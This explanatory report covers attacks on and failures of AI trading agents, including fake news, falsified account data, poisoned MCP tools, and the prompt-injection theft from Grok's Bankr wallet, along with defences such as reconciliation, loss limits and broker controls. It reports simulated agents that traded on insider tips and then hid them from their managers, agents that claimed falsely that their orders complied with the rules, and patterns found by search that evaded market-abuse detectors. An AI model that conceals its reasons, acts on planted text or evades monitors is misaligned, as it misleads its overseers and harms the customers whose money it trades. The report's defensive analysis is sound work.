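The test replayed prices from October 2025 for about 100 shares in the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange. Each agent started with $5,000. The results leave out fees and the difference between quoted prices and the prices agents would actually get, so they overstate the performance of agents that trade often. Yan and colleagues do not name the language models behind the agents.

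TradeTrap tested two agent designs. The adaptive agent chose which tools to call and in what order, much as a chat assistant connected to a broker does. The procedural agent always analysed the shares, then decided what to hold, then placed the orders. In each run, the researchers changed only one thing in the system.

| What the researchers changed | Adaptive agent | Procedural agent |
|---|---|---|
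| Nothing | +7.81% | +0.91% |
| Gave it genuine news | +11.59% | Not reported |
| Gave it fake news | +5.26% | +5.83% |
| Reversed parts of its instructions | +0.89% | +0.57% |
| Added fake trades to its saved records | +1.88% | −0.17% |
| Falsified its current holdings | +9.83% | −61.02% |

Each figure comes from a single reported result. Wang's repeated runs of the same model ended far apart, so chance could explain much of the 6.3-point gap between the results with genuine and fake news. But chance is not a plausible explanation for a 61% loss by an agent whose portfolio value otherwise barely changed.

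### What fake news did

The researchers spread invented crises and technological breakthroughs through the agents' news and social media feeds, but kept share prices real. The adaptive agent, which started with $5,000, still made a profit of $263, about $317 less than it made with genuine news.

Even genuine news changed the agent's trading. Without news, its largest holding never exceeded 39% of the account. The peak was 80% with genuine news and 77% with fake news. Access to news apparently led the agent to bet more on single companies, and the fake stories then misdirected some of those bets.

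The procedural agent returned 5.83% with fake news. Yan and colleagues describe this as close to its normal result and credit its fixed stages. But its clean runs elsewhere in the paper returned less than 1%, and none of the reported runs used genuine news, so the effect of the fake stories on its return is unclear. The agent did keep its money spread out, with no more than 19% in any one share.

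Newer models also act on false reports. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three models 300 shares in a company and an unsourced headline saying that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold all or nearly all of the shares every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 77% of cases. The models had to answer with a single order, so they could refuse to trade but could not check the headline first.

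The same models then received four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold every time they were shown a fake press release from 2000 that had cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Luna was more careful with a 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon. It held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually replying that the report needed confirmation.

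Gemini also seemed cautious about the Associated Press tweet, but only because it had memorized the original. It sold in 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. When Wang and Saxena changed the name to "the President", it sold in 96% of cases. An attacker would write a new hoax, which the model could not have memorized.

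### Why false holdings did more damage

An agent decides how much to trade by comparing its target holdings with the holdings shown in its account data. If a fake story leads it to buy $1,000 of the wrong share, it stops after buying that amount. But if its account data wrongly show that the order never filled, it buys another $1,000 at the next check, and again at the one after that.

Suppose an agent has $5,000 and a target of ten shares, priced at $100 each. The price does not change and every order fills, but the reported holding stays at zero.

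| Checks so far | True holding | Share of the account's value | Loss if the price then falls 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 shares, $1,000 | 20% | $50 |
| 2 | 20 shares, $2,000 | 40% | $100 |
| 5 | 50 shares, $5,000 | 100% | $250 |
| 10, using $5,000 of margin | 100 shares, $10,000 | 200% | $500 |

The agent's reasoning can be sound at every step. It wants ten shares, reads that it has none, and orders ten.

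Yan and colleagues fed the adaptive agent false information by always reporting that it held none of a particular stock. The agent kept buying, and its average exposure (the value of its positions relative to the value of the account) rose from 74.58% to 87.62%. Because the stock's price rose that month, the agent made more money than it had with correct data, so a customer who checked only the return would have seen nothing wrong.

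The procedural agent received the opposite error. Its data always showed shares to sell, so it kept selling after it had none left. The simulation allowed short selling, so each further sale added to a short position.

This can do more damage than repeated buying. Take an account with $5,000 in cash and no shares, whose data always show ten. The agent sells ten shares at $100 at each of ten checks. It now has $15,000 in cash and owes 100 shares worth $10,000, so the account is still worth $5,000. If the price rises to $130, buying the shares back costs $13,000, and the account is worth:

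$15,000 − $13,000 = $2,000

A 30% price rise has cost the account 60% of its value. The agent has sold no more shares, but its exposure has risen from 200% to 650% because the shares it owes are worth more and the account is worth less.

In TradeTrap, the procedural agent's $5,000 shrank to $1,928.82, a loss of 61.4% (the paper's results table gives 61.02%). Its average exposure rose from 20.78% to 646.86%, and at its lowest point the account was down 92% from its peak. Yan and colleagues found that the agent timed its trades about as well as before.

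A real broker would probably have stopped this agent sooner. US rules limit a customer's initial leverage on shares to two to one, as Wang and Saxena note in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), and a broker can close a short position before its losses use up the account. The market also happened to rise that month. If it had fallen, the short position would have made money and the adaptive agent's repeated purchases would have lost money.

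The two main results also come from different agents, and the adaptive agent earned more with false holdings than with fake news. The returns alone therefore do not show that false account data is worse. The stronger reason to think so is that false account data makes exposure grow with every order, whatever the market does.

The falsified holding stayed the same no matter how much the agent traded. In a milder test, the researchers periodically added fake trades to the agents' saved records. Those records still included real trades, which may be why the losses were much smaller.

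### Poisoned tools

An agent gets both its news and its account data through tools, so an attacker who controls a tool can falsify either. Yan and colleagues replaced the MCP server that supplied prices and social media posts with a fake one. The fake server behaved normally until a chosen date, then showed Microsoft's shares down 61% at $200 and Apple's down 60% at $100. The adaptive agent treated the low prices as a bargain and bought both stocks.

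The next day the fake server showed prices back above their old level, and the agent sold everything, recording a gain of about $3,000 that was never available in the real market. On the third day it listed nine Apple shares among its holdings, although it had sold them the day before. Yan and colleagues attribute the error to the sudden price swings. One log isn't enough to establish the cause, but it is some evidence that false prices may also lead an agent to lose track of what it owns.

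Attackers can also poison the tool descriptions that an MCP server sends to the model by adding text meant to steer the model. Wang and Saxena cite the MCPTox benchmark, in which such attacks succeeded up to 72.8% of the time across 20 general-purpose agents. Because this is the highest rate and the agents were not trading, it does not predict how often an attack on a brokerage agent would work.

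A customer could be at risk even if her broker's server is secure. If she also connects her agent to a free news tool from an unknown developer, the model reads the descriptions of the broker's tools and the news tool together, and text in the news tool's description could affect the orders the model sends to the broker.

### A theft from Grok's wallet

A real theft in 2026 depended on one automated system acting on another's output. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, answers questions publicly on X. It also had a cryptocurrency wallet at the service Bankr, whose bot carries out commands that people post on X. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's founder as saying that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and only Grok's X account controlled it.

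On 4 May, according to the AI Incident Database, an attacker posted a coded message to Grok. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that Grok decoded the message in a public reply, which Bankr's bot treated as an order to transfer tokens. The attacker had first given Grok's wallet a digital collectible that reportedly unlocked its transfer functions. CryptoSlate could not check the wording of the original message because the attacker later deleted it.

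The transfer moved 3 billion tokens worth between $150,000 and $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database. Bankr said about 80% of the money came back, while the rest remained in dispute.

Grok may have only translated a message when asked. Bankr's bot moved the money because it did not distinguish between a translation Grok had posted and an order to spend Grok's money.

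### Checking where information comes from

A digital signature lets software confirm who issued a message and that nobody has altered it. If the agent's software had accepted only prices signed by the real data provider, it could have rejected the fake server's prices. None of the 26 options-trading systems that Wang and Saxena scored authenticates its text sources or cross-checks its market data.

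But a signature cannot show that a message is true. The four hoaxes reached the public through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press release on a wire service. Wang and Saxena conclude that checking only the source label would probably have passed all of them. A signature that only Eli Lilly could produce might have exposed one of the four, a fake tweet in the company's name. A signature would not have helped Bankr, because the reply came from Grok's real account.

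Checking a second source can catch a false claim from a genuine sender. Wang and Saxena tested this in a simulated market where 400 agents held the same stock and traded as the three models had. A fake headline pushed the price down about 9.6%. When the agents acted only on headlines that a second source confirmed, the price fell 0.1%, the same as it did with no agents in the market.

This result assumes that no second source repeats the false headline, but in practice one outlet may copy another. When the check failed for half of the agents, the price still fell by at least 5% in 88% of runs. Sources that look separate may also reach the agent through one tool, as the false prices and posts did in TradeTrap, so a second price feed needs its own connection.

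### Separating instructions from data

Another defence keeps the owner's instructions separate from everything else the agent reads. One design, CaMeL, fixes the sequence of steps before the agent reads any outside text, so a web page or post cannot add a new step. If Bankr's bot treated any suitably worded post from Grok as an order, it lacked this separation.

Training models to ignore planted instructions is less reliable on its own. Wang and Saxena cite tests in which such instructions succeeded in 10.7% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

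Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not have changed the results with fake news, because a headline about an investigation contains no instruction and the agent is supposed to consider it. False records of the agent's holdings contain no instruction either.

### Reconciling with the broker

Reconciliation uses ordinary code to compare the holdings shown to the agent with the broker's records and to stop trading if they differ. In the example of repeated buying, the broker's records would show ten shares after the first order, while the agent's data showed none. The code would block the second order, leaving exposure at 20%. Even without the broker's list of holdings, the code could detect that cash had fallen by $1,000 and no shares had arrived.

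Yan and colleagues recommend verifying the account's state but did not test this as a defence. This check would very likely have caught both cases of falsified holdings, because the simulation kept a correct record of every trade. The check has to fetch the broker's records by a separate route, since a second request through the compromised tool would return the same false answer. It also has to allow for orders still open or only partly filled, or it will halt the agent unnecessarily.

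### When every sentence is true

An attacker does not need to write anything false. Wang and Saxena's options paper gives an example using put options, which give the buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price. Suppose an agent sells a put at $100 and buys another at $95 as protection, keeping $1 a share after paying for it. If the shares become worthless, it must buy them at $100 but can sell them at $95:

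- With the protection: ($5 − $1) × 100 = $400 lost
- Without it: ($100 − $1) × 100 = $9,900 lost

An agent might read in an accurate article that such protection usually expires worthless and reduces returns. It might then skip the second option and risk about 25 times as much, even though its view of the share hasn't changed.

Nobody has yet measured this attack on options agents, and Wang and Saxena found no public report of an autonomous options agent losing real money. They cite an experiment in which changing the layout, order or commentary around the same figures altered the decisions of product-pricing agents built on 12 different models.

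Signatures would confirm that the article is genuine, and a second source would confirm its facts. Separating instructions from data would not help, since the article contains no instruction. Collecting more opinions might balance it. *TrustTrade* (2026) describes a system that weighs several sources by credibility, but states that the reports its models write may still contain omissions and biased framing.

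Reconciliation does not depend on the text, so it still works when every sentence in the text is true. It would correct an out-of-date holding, for example, but it would not stop the unprotected put, because the agent's record of its holdings is already correct and the agent has chosen a worse trade.

A loss limit in code would stop the order without having to assess the article. The code calculates the most that the whole order could lose, which is $9,900, and rejects the order if the customer's limit is $500.

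Wang and Saxena also tested such controls against true news. When a share's real value fell by 8%, their 400 agents sold so heavily that the price dropped 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. The agents' owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. Two automatic controls brought the final price within 0.1% of the new value. One froze new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, and the other stopped any agent that had lost 3% of a full position. The freeze also caused false alarms. In a calm hour with no news, it halted the agents that traded like Gemini 2.4 times on average.

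## Insider trading and self-matching in simulated markets

An agent can break market rules even when nobody gives it false information. It may trade on information it has no right to use, or its own orders may trade with each other. Both have happened in researchers' simulations where the agent had a legitimate task and was not told to break any rules.

### Trading on an inside tip

In US law, insider trading means trading securities on the basis of important nonpublic information, in breach of a duty of trust or confidence, and with a culpable state of mind. Mondaq's *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* sets out these elements and notes that no reported case has yet dealt with insider trading by or through an AI model. It suggests asking whether people designed a system that foreseeably let inside information influence its trades, rather than whether a machine can commit the offence.

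The problem could affect ordinary customers who own shares in their employer. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Employee Share Plans* describes a hypothetical executive in Britain who tells an agent to keep those shares below 25% of her portfolio. She has £250,000 of them in a portfolio of £1 million. After learning that next week's results will be bad, she moves £200,000 of cash to an account the agent doesn't monitor. The shares now make up 31% of the holdings the agent monitors, so it sells some. The agent has followed its rule, but she may have used inside information by changing what it measured. An agent that also reads her work email could learn of the bad results itself.

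In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had GPT-4 play an investment manager under pressure to perform. They gave it an inside tip and later had it report its trade to a fictional manager. They did not tell it to lie. GPT-4 traded on the tip and then avoided disclosing it (Shkolnikov, 2026, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*). The experimenters also varied the instructions, from emphasising profit to strongly discouraging the behaviour, which substantially changed how often GPT-4 made the trade.

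*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapts this scenario for seven models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek-R1 families. The agent reads a public recommendation to hold a share and a private tip that the company is about to merge. It decides whether to trade, reports its reasons to its manager, and then answers a direct question about whether it knew of the merger. The researchers ran each combination of model, instructions and pressure 100 times with a single agent and 100 times with a team of three that gathered information, recommended a strategy and made the decision.

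| | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in the report, among runs that traded on it | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Still hid it when asked, among runs that hid it in the report | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all of these, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

The last row multiplies the other three. For single agents, 0.354 × 0.908 × 0.965 = 0.310. Agents that traded on the tip hid the fact about nine times in ten, whether they worked alone or in a team. The teams' overall rate was higher mainly because they made the trade more often. Their instructions may have contributed, since the agent that gathered information was told to pass on relevant public and private signals.

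The worst results came under what Onyame and colleagues call existential pressure, where teams traded on the tip in 95.6% of runs. Even when told to behave ethically, teams under this pressure made the trade and kept hiding the reason in 80% of runs.

These rates don't apply to the assistants that customers connect to brokers in 2026. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the largest has 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Another language model classified the answers, so some classifications may be wrong.

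Training can reduce the behaviour. Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of them about insider trading, and the share of team runs in which the models did all three fell from 62% to 30%. A second stage of training cut it to 15%. A model's developer could do this training, but a customer who uses a hosted model usually can't.

Shkolnikov doubts that the 2023 experiment shows a model forming its own intention to deceive. The experimenters supplied the role and the goal, and a model that chooses words partly at random may give a false answer even when it rated a truthful one as more likely. He proposes comparing how often a model that made the trade denies it with how often a model that did not make the trade falsely confesses. Only the false denial protects a gain, so if false denials are much more common, the benefit of misleading someone is probably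 influencing the answer.

A customer has a problem either way, because the account has made the trade and the report is false. Shkolnikov also argues that a model may make up its explanation after the trade. An agent's stated reason is therefore weak evidence of why it traded. A record of everything the agent read before placing the order is more useful, since it at least shows whether the tip was there.

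A size limit would not catch an insider trade, which can look like any other order. Mondaq advises firms not to give a model inside information about a company whose securities it may trade. A customer could likewise keep her work email away from her trading agent. She could also use a list of permitted shares, such as the one Webull's local server offers, and leave her employer off it.

### Newer models and written rules

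The leading models of 2026 also submit orders that break rules stated in their prompts. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave each model $100,000 to trade in a simulated market for ten days, with three decisions a day. The prompt included the market's rules, such as one market's ban on trades more than 10% above or below the previous close. Code rejected any order that broke a rule or that the account could not support.

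| Model | Orders rejected | Sessions with no orders | Orders rejected, leaving out those sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 42.5% | About 15% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 10.7% | About 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 17.2% | About 23% |

Luo and colleagues counted a session without orders as having no rejections, which favours a model that often places no orders. The last column removes this advantage by dividing the first figure by the share of sessions with at least one order. On that measure, GPT-6 Astra does slightly worse than Claude Fable.

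Some rejections were partly due to the prompt, which left out details such as how many shares the account had bought that day. But nearly all of Claude Fable's rejected orders broke a market rule, rather than just exceeding the account's cash or holdings. All three models had more orders rejected when the prompt gave them an aggressive personality. Astra's rejection rate was 14.6% with an aggressive personality and 3.2% with a conservative one.

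A model's stated reason for an order can reveal little. After a share had risen from $102.30 to $118.10, DeepSeek V4 Pro, an older model, wrote that this was "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It then ordered the sale of 900 shares at $118.10 and stated that the order complied with every rule. The code rejected the order because the highest permitted price was $112.53.

Such explanations can also mislead a second model that reviews the orders. Luo and colleagues showed Claude Fable 128 orders that the code had rejected. It wrongly approved 8 of them when it saw only the rules, the account and the order, and 19 when it also saw the trader's explanation. With an added instruction to check the order explicitly, it approved 2. The other three reviewing models showed no clear effect. A reviewing model should probably therefore check the order against the account before it reads any explanation.

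### How an account trades with itself

A self-match is a trade between two orders from the same account. An exchange's order book lists the limit orders waiting to trade. The highest price anyone will pay is the best bid, and the lowest price anyone will accept is the best offer. A market maker places orders to buy and to sell and tries to earn the gap between their prices, so it has to keep replacing its orders as the market price moves.

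Suppose an agent bids $99.99 for ten shares and offers ten at $100.01. A minute later the market has risen, and the agent bids $100.04 without cancelling its old offer. If nobody has taken that offer, it is the lowest in the book, and the new bid matches it. The account buys ten shares from itself at $100.01.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) uses the term wash trading for self-matching that fabricates volume. A careless agent can leave the same kind of trading record, and its owner may then have to explain that the self-matching was unintentional.

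*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by accident. The study ran 1,680 simulated sessions of 12 minutes each, 1,440 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5. Every minute, the model received the order book, its own open orders, its completed trades and the reason for any rejection, and replied with new orders. In half the sessions it had to buy 40 lots (fixed units of trading) cheaply, and in the other half it had to make a market, which means offering both to buy and to sell.

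Neither model self-matched while buying. When Sonnet made a market without a gate or a reminder, it self-matched in 10 of 30 sessions. Haiku did so in 2 of 120. Sonnet traded more and often quoted several prices at once, which gave its orders more chances to match each other. It could have avoided these trades, because each prompt listed its open orders. The models ran without extended reasoning, so they might make fewer such mistakes in normal use.

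Carelessness is a more likely cause than a willingness to manipulate. In a separate test, Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet to devise manipulative orders that would escape surveillance, and it refused in all 240 rounds. They tried only one wording of the request, but the refusals suggest that a model can be unwilling to manipulate a market and still produce trades that look like manipulation.

The study is a preprint, and its simulated market had only one security and one account under test. Sonnet's self-matching rate of a third of sessions is therefore not an estimate of how often agents self-match on a real exchange.

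### Stopping an order or flagging it later

A gate rejects any order that breaks pre-trade limits. A detector examines the record of orders afterwards and raises an alert if it finds a suspicious pattern. US rules require brokers to have pre-trade limits, though not the ones tested here.

Nandi and colleagues built two gates. The basic gate rejected any order that would trade with the account's own waiting orders. It also rejected very large orders, and orders that would leave the account with orders at a third price on the same side of the book. The stricter gate also capped the total size of the account's open orders on each side.

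Their detector looked for self-matches and for signs of spoofing, which means placing orders without intending to trade them, in order to move the price. Every alert that Haiku and Sonnet set off was for a self-match. But *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a trading program with profit as its only goal learned to spoof by trial and error, without anyone asking it to.

The stricter gate was the only one tested with Sonnet. The table shows its market-making sessions.

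| Gate and prompt | Sessions with a self-match | Average two-sided fills |
|---|---|---|
| No gate, task only | 10 of 30 | 22.9 lots |
| No gate, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 20.4 lots |
| Stricter gate, task only | 0 of 30 | 18.1 lots |
| Stricter gate, with reminder | 0 of 30 | 18.7 lots |

Two-sided fills, the smaller of the lots bought and the lots sold, measure how much market making the agent did. Nandi and colleagues compared sessions on the same price paths and found that the gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by an average of 3.2 lots, or about 15%.

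The gate rejected 89 of Sonnet's orders:

- 63 would have put the account at too many prices on one side.
- 16 would have traded with the account's own orders.
- 9 would have exceeded the cap on total size.

These add up to 88, and the paper does not explain the remaining rejection. Most of the blocked orders were therefore unrelated to self-matching. A market maker can have good reasons to quote several prices. A gate that blocked only self-matches would also have eliminated them, probably with far fewer rejections, but the study did not test one.

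Part of the 15% may not be a real loss. Each self-match adds to both the lots bought and the lots sold, so unless the count excludes self-matches, blocking them lowers it even though the agent loses no trades with others.

### What controls cost other traders

The researchers also ran the gates on simple trading scripts with legitimate tasks. Two scripts bought gradually and lost nothing under the stricter gate. Most retail customers who use an agent to buy shares would probably be in a similar position.

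A script that made a market in large sizes lost much more of its trading, mainly because a further check blocked new orders from accounts that cancelled nearly all their orders. Market makers cancel constantly because they keep replacing their quotes. In 12-minute sessions, the gate with this check cut the script's trading by 14%, from 60.5 lots to 51.8. In one-hour sessions, it cut trading by 75%, from 300.6 lots to 74.4. The check counted cancellations over the previous 30 minutes, so it could block the script repeatedly in the longer sessions. A broker that tested this control for only 12 minutes would badly underestimate how much it reduces trading.

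Tighter limits can also hurt customers who trade less actively. When Nandi and colleagues halved the cap on total size, the market maker could hardly trade, and one of the scripts that bought gradually completed 20 percentage points less of its purchase.

### A reminder in the prompt

Adding one sentence about proper conduct to Sonnet's prompt reduced the number of sessions with self-matches from 10 in 30 to 2 in 30, with no detectable loss of fills. These counts are small, and the 30 sessions in each group used only 15 different price paths, but the sentence is easy to add.

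The same sentence made Haiku worse at its task. Its two-sided fills fell by 2.8 lots, or about a fifth, without a detectable reduction in self-matches, which were already rare. Haiku also gave replies that the software could not read in 45 of its 360 market-making sessions with the reminder, compared with 4 of 360 without it. A customer who relies on a reminder would therefore need to test it again whenever the model changes.

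Self-matches also still occurred in two sessions with the reminder, but in none with the gate. Adding the reminder to the gate made little difference to Sonnet's fills, so a customer could use both.

### Why zero alerts do not prove compliance

The gate brought the alerts to zero, but Sonnet still submitted 16 orders that would have matched its own. The gate rejected all of them, so the detector had no self-matches to flag. A test of whether an agent has improved should therefore count its rejected orders as well as its alerts.

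The same thing can happen with limits on size. Suppose other traders usually have 10 lots waiting at the best price. The gate allows an account up to twice that amount on one side, or 20 lots, but one of the detector's rules requires at least three times that amount, or 30 lots. No account that passes the gate can set off that rule. In general, the rule can't produce an alert if the gate's multiple, *m*, is less than the detector's, *k*. A count of zero alerts then shows that the gate works, but not whether the detector does.

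A detector can also miss conduct that its rules do not cover. Nandi and colleagues used automated search to find order patterns that profited from moving the simulated price without triggering any of their detection rules. A second detector, trained on examples, caught all of these patterns. But its training examples were of the same general type, and it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by the legitimate large market maker.

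An alert doesn't prove a breach either. In another test, the original rules flagged a legitimate market maker in 34 of 40 sessions because it replaced its quotes every three minutes, just inside the rules' time window. The alerts stopped when it waited slightly longer between replacements, although its purpose had not changed.

Current language models are not obviously better at this job. Luo and colleagues asked four of them to identify manipulation in 900 trading records and scored them on a scale where 100 means no missed cases and no false alerts. The models scored between 60.6 and 70.9, while a simple statistical classifier scored 89.2. The classifier had the advantage of training on 900 labelled examples, while the models had seen none. The models had also relied partly on account names that revealed each trader's role, and their scores had been 8 to 18 points higher before the researchers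 replaced those names with neutral ones.

Kimi K3 had the highest score of the four and found about 92% of the manipulative records, but only about 60% of its alerts were correct. Half the records in the test were manipulative, so it must have flagged roughly six in ten of the legitimate ones. If only one record in a hundred were manipulative, a model with the same error rates would raise more than 60 false alerts for every correct one.

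## Spending and order limits, from Knight Capital to Coinbase's agent accounts

Nandi and colleagues tested gates in a simulation, but US brokers with direct access to an exchange have had to check real orders since 2011. On 1 August 2012 one of them, Knight Capital, lost more than $460 million because it lacked an adequate check at the last point before its orders reached the market. Its software, which contained no language model, kept repeating orders that had already been filled, much as an agent in a loop can.

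### How 212 orders became millions

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the failure to a router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router ran on eight servers. In late July Knight installed new code on seven of them, but a technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked his work. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on that function, so orders with the setting activated it again on that server.

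The old function originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest the function. Without the counter, the function kept sending small orders for each of the 212 customer orders that reached it. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

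The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on order size would probably have let most of them through. Knight needed a check that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router had already bought 1,000, the check would have blocked the next order. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

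Knight also had a position limit that could have contained the damage. Trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order went into a holding account with a $2 million limit, but no code stopped orders when the account exceeded it. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion. If they had built up evenly over the 45 minutes, at about $2.5 million a second, they would have passed the limit within the first second.

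### Why staff could not stop the orders

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled" (Power Peg was the old function). Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen. The screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm, it lagged when trading was heavy, and it could not block orders. The holding account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

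Knight had no procedure for such an emergency. Its engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too.

A kill switch would have let Knight's staff stop the orders before they found the cause. The SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic kill switch that shut down some strategies when their losses passed a limit.

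Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### What the market access rule requires

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or on an alternative trading system, a private venue that also matches orders. They must set credit or capital thresholds in advance, for each customer and for the broker as a whole, and block orders that would exceed them. They must also block orders as erroneous if they fall outside set limits on price or size or appear to be duplicates. The size limits must cover orders placed over a short period as well as single orders. Brokers must review their controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them.

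The SEC's rule, *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access*, puts these checks under the broker's direct and exclusive control. A cap that customers can change on their own computers, such as the one in tastytrade's server, therefore cannot replace the broker's checks.

A warning is not enough either. Mondaq's *Broker-Dealer Settles FINRA Charges for Failure to Implement Risk Management Controls* describes a broker whose system only warned staff about orders of more than 10,000 shares. Staff could override the warning without a manager's review, and the broker had no control against duplicate orders.

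The rule makes no exception for orders written by software. It covers customers who direct their own trading through a broker's access, so an agent's order for shares must pass the same checks as a person's when it goes to an exchange. The firm with access to the exchange is responsible for the checks, and it may not be the customer's own broker. For example, the orders that set off Knight's failure came from other brokers. The rule covers only securities, so it does not apply to an agent's trades in bitcoin or bitcoin futures.

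The financial checks in the SEC's market access rule are mainly meant to protect the broker and the market. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC release that adopted the rule, describes the aim as limiting the broker's financial exposure. If an agent spends a customer's $10,000 on shares she did not want, the broker still gets paid, and its credit check does not block the order. The broker has no way of knowing that she meant to spend $500, so she needs her own limit on what the agent can spend.

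### Coinbase's limits for agents

The crypto exchange Coinbase offers such limits in two products. The first, Agentic Wallets, came out in February 2026 and gives an agent its own wallet. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) lists a cap on each transaction and on each session. The private keys, which authorise payments, stay in Coinbase's infrastructure, where the model cannot read them and use them to bypass the caps.

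The wallet comes in two versions. The command-line version can trade tokens, and a transaction cap like this could have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer. According to Coinbase's documentation, the agent in the MCP version can pay only for services that use x402, a protocol for automatic online payments. The owner sets the caps in the wallet's interface, and the agent cannot change them.

The launch post does not define a session. If restarting the agent begins a new session and renews its budget, an agent that crashes and restarts ten times in an hour could spend ten times the intended amount.

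The second product, Coinbase for Agents, launched on 11 June 2026 and connects an outside agent to the customer's existing Coinbase account. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that users set spending limits when they connect. But Coinbase's launch post said that customers would "soon" be able to set a maximum trade size, a spending limit and rules on what the agent could interact with. At launch, the product instead offered an isolated portfolio, which let the agent trade with separate funds without seeing the customer's other holdings.

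Coinbase has since added two limits, one on the value of a single order and one on the total value of all orders in the past 24 hours. Coinbase's servers check every new or edited order against both, so neither the agent nor text in its prompt can change them. If the customer sets no limits, there is no cap.

| | Agentic Wallets | Coinbase for Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Money the agent can use | Its own wallet | The portfolios the customer selects |
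| Cap on one order or payment | Per transaction | Per order |
| Cap on the total | Per session | Per rolling 24 hours |
| Permitted assets | Any token on the Base blockchain, in the version that trades | No list of permitted assets; isolated portfolios allow only spot crypto |
| Where Coinbase applies the caps | In its wallet security software | On its trading servers |

Spot crypto means buying the coins themselves, without leverage. US futures are available only in the customer's default portfolio, so a customer who wants her agent to trade them has to give it access to that portfolio and cannot confine the riskiest trades to a separate one.

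Isolation also depends on the permissions the user grants. The agent cannot withdraw money from Coinbase, but if it has permission to make transfers, it can move funds between the portfolios it is allowed to use, and the spending limits do not cover those transfers. If the user selects both the main portfolio and the agent's, the agent may be able to refill its own from the main one.

The limits do not apply to orders that close a position, or to profit targets and stop-losses attached to an order. These exemptions are sensible, because a cap that blocked a stop-loss could make a loss worse. But they also let an agent fooled by a false headline close a good position of any size.

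Payments for data have a separate cap of 5 USDC each (USDC is a digital coin worth about a dollar). The customer can tell the agent to spend no more than $1 on research, but Coinbase warns that its servers do not enforce this limit. An agent that paid $5 every second would spend $100 in 20 seconds, unless another control stopped it.

### A loop in a $10,000 account

Suppose a customer has $10,000 in cash at an exchange and caps each order at $500. A fault makes her agent send a $500 purchase every second. Each order passes, and after 20 seconds the agent has committed everything:

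20 × $500 = $10,000

Coinbase's *Trading Rules* require a customer to have enough available balance to cover an order and its fees. Coinbase puts a hold on that amount once the customer places the order, and the next order fails only because there isn't enough money left to cover it.

With a further cap of $2,000 a day, the agent can place four orders. The fifth would bring the total to $2,500, so the exchange rejects it, and $8,000 stays in cash.

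If the daily cap resets at midnight and the fault begins a few seconds before, the agent can place four orders before midnight and four after, spending $4,000 in under ten seconds. Coinbase's rolling 24-hour limit prevents this because the first four orders still count after midnight.

A rolling limit does not end the loop, though. Once the first orders fall outside the 24-hour window, the agent can buy again. If nobody intervenes, it places four orders at the start and four more every 24 hours, emptying the account in four days instead of 20 seconds.

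The customer has to use those four days to stop the agent. Setting a Coinbase spending limit to zero pauses all the agent's orders, and she can still cancel existing ones. She can also revoke the connection in her Coinbase security settings. Clearing the chat or deleting the agent's local instructions does not revoke its access.

She may not notice in time. Rejected orders are the earliest sign of trouble, but the rejection notices may go only to the agent, as Knight's warnings went to people who did not read them. The program that runs the agent could pause it after several rejections in a row and send her a message.

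### The same $500 with leverage

A $500 purchase of bitcoin without leverage loses $50 if the price falls 10%. With ten times leverage, $500 supports a $5,000 position, and the same fall costs:

$5,000 × 10% = $500

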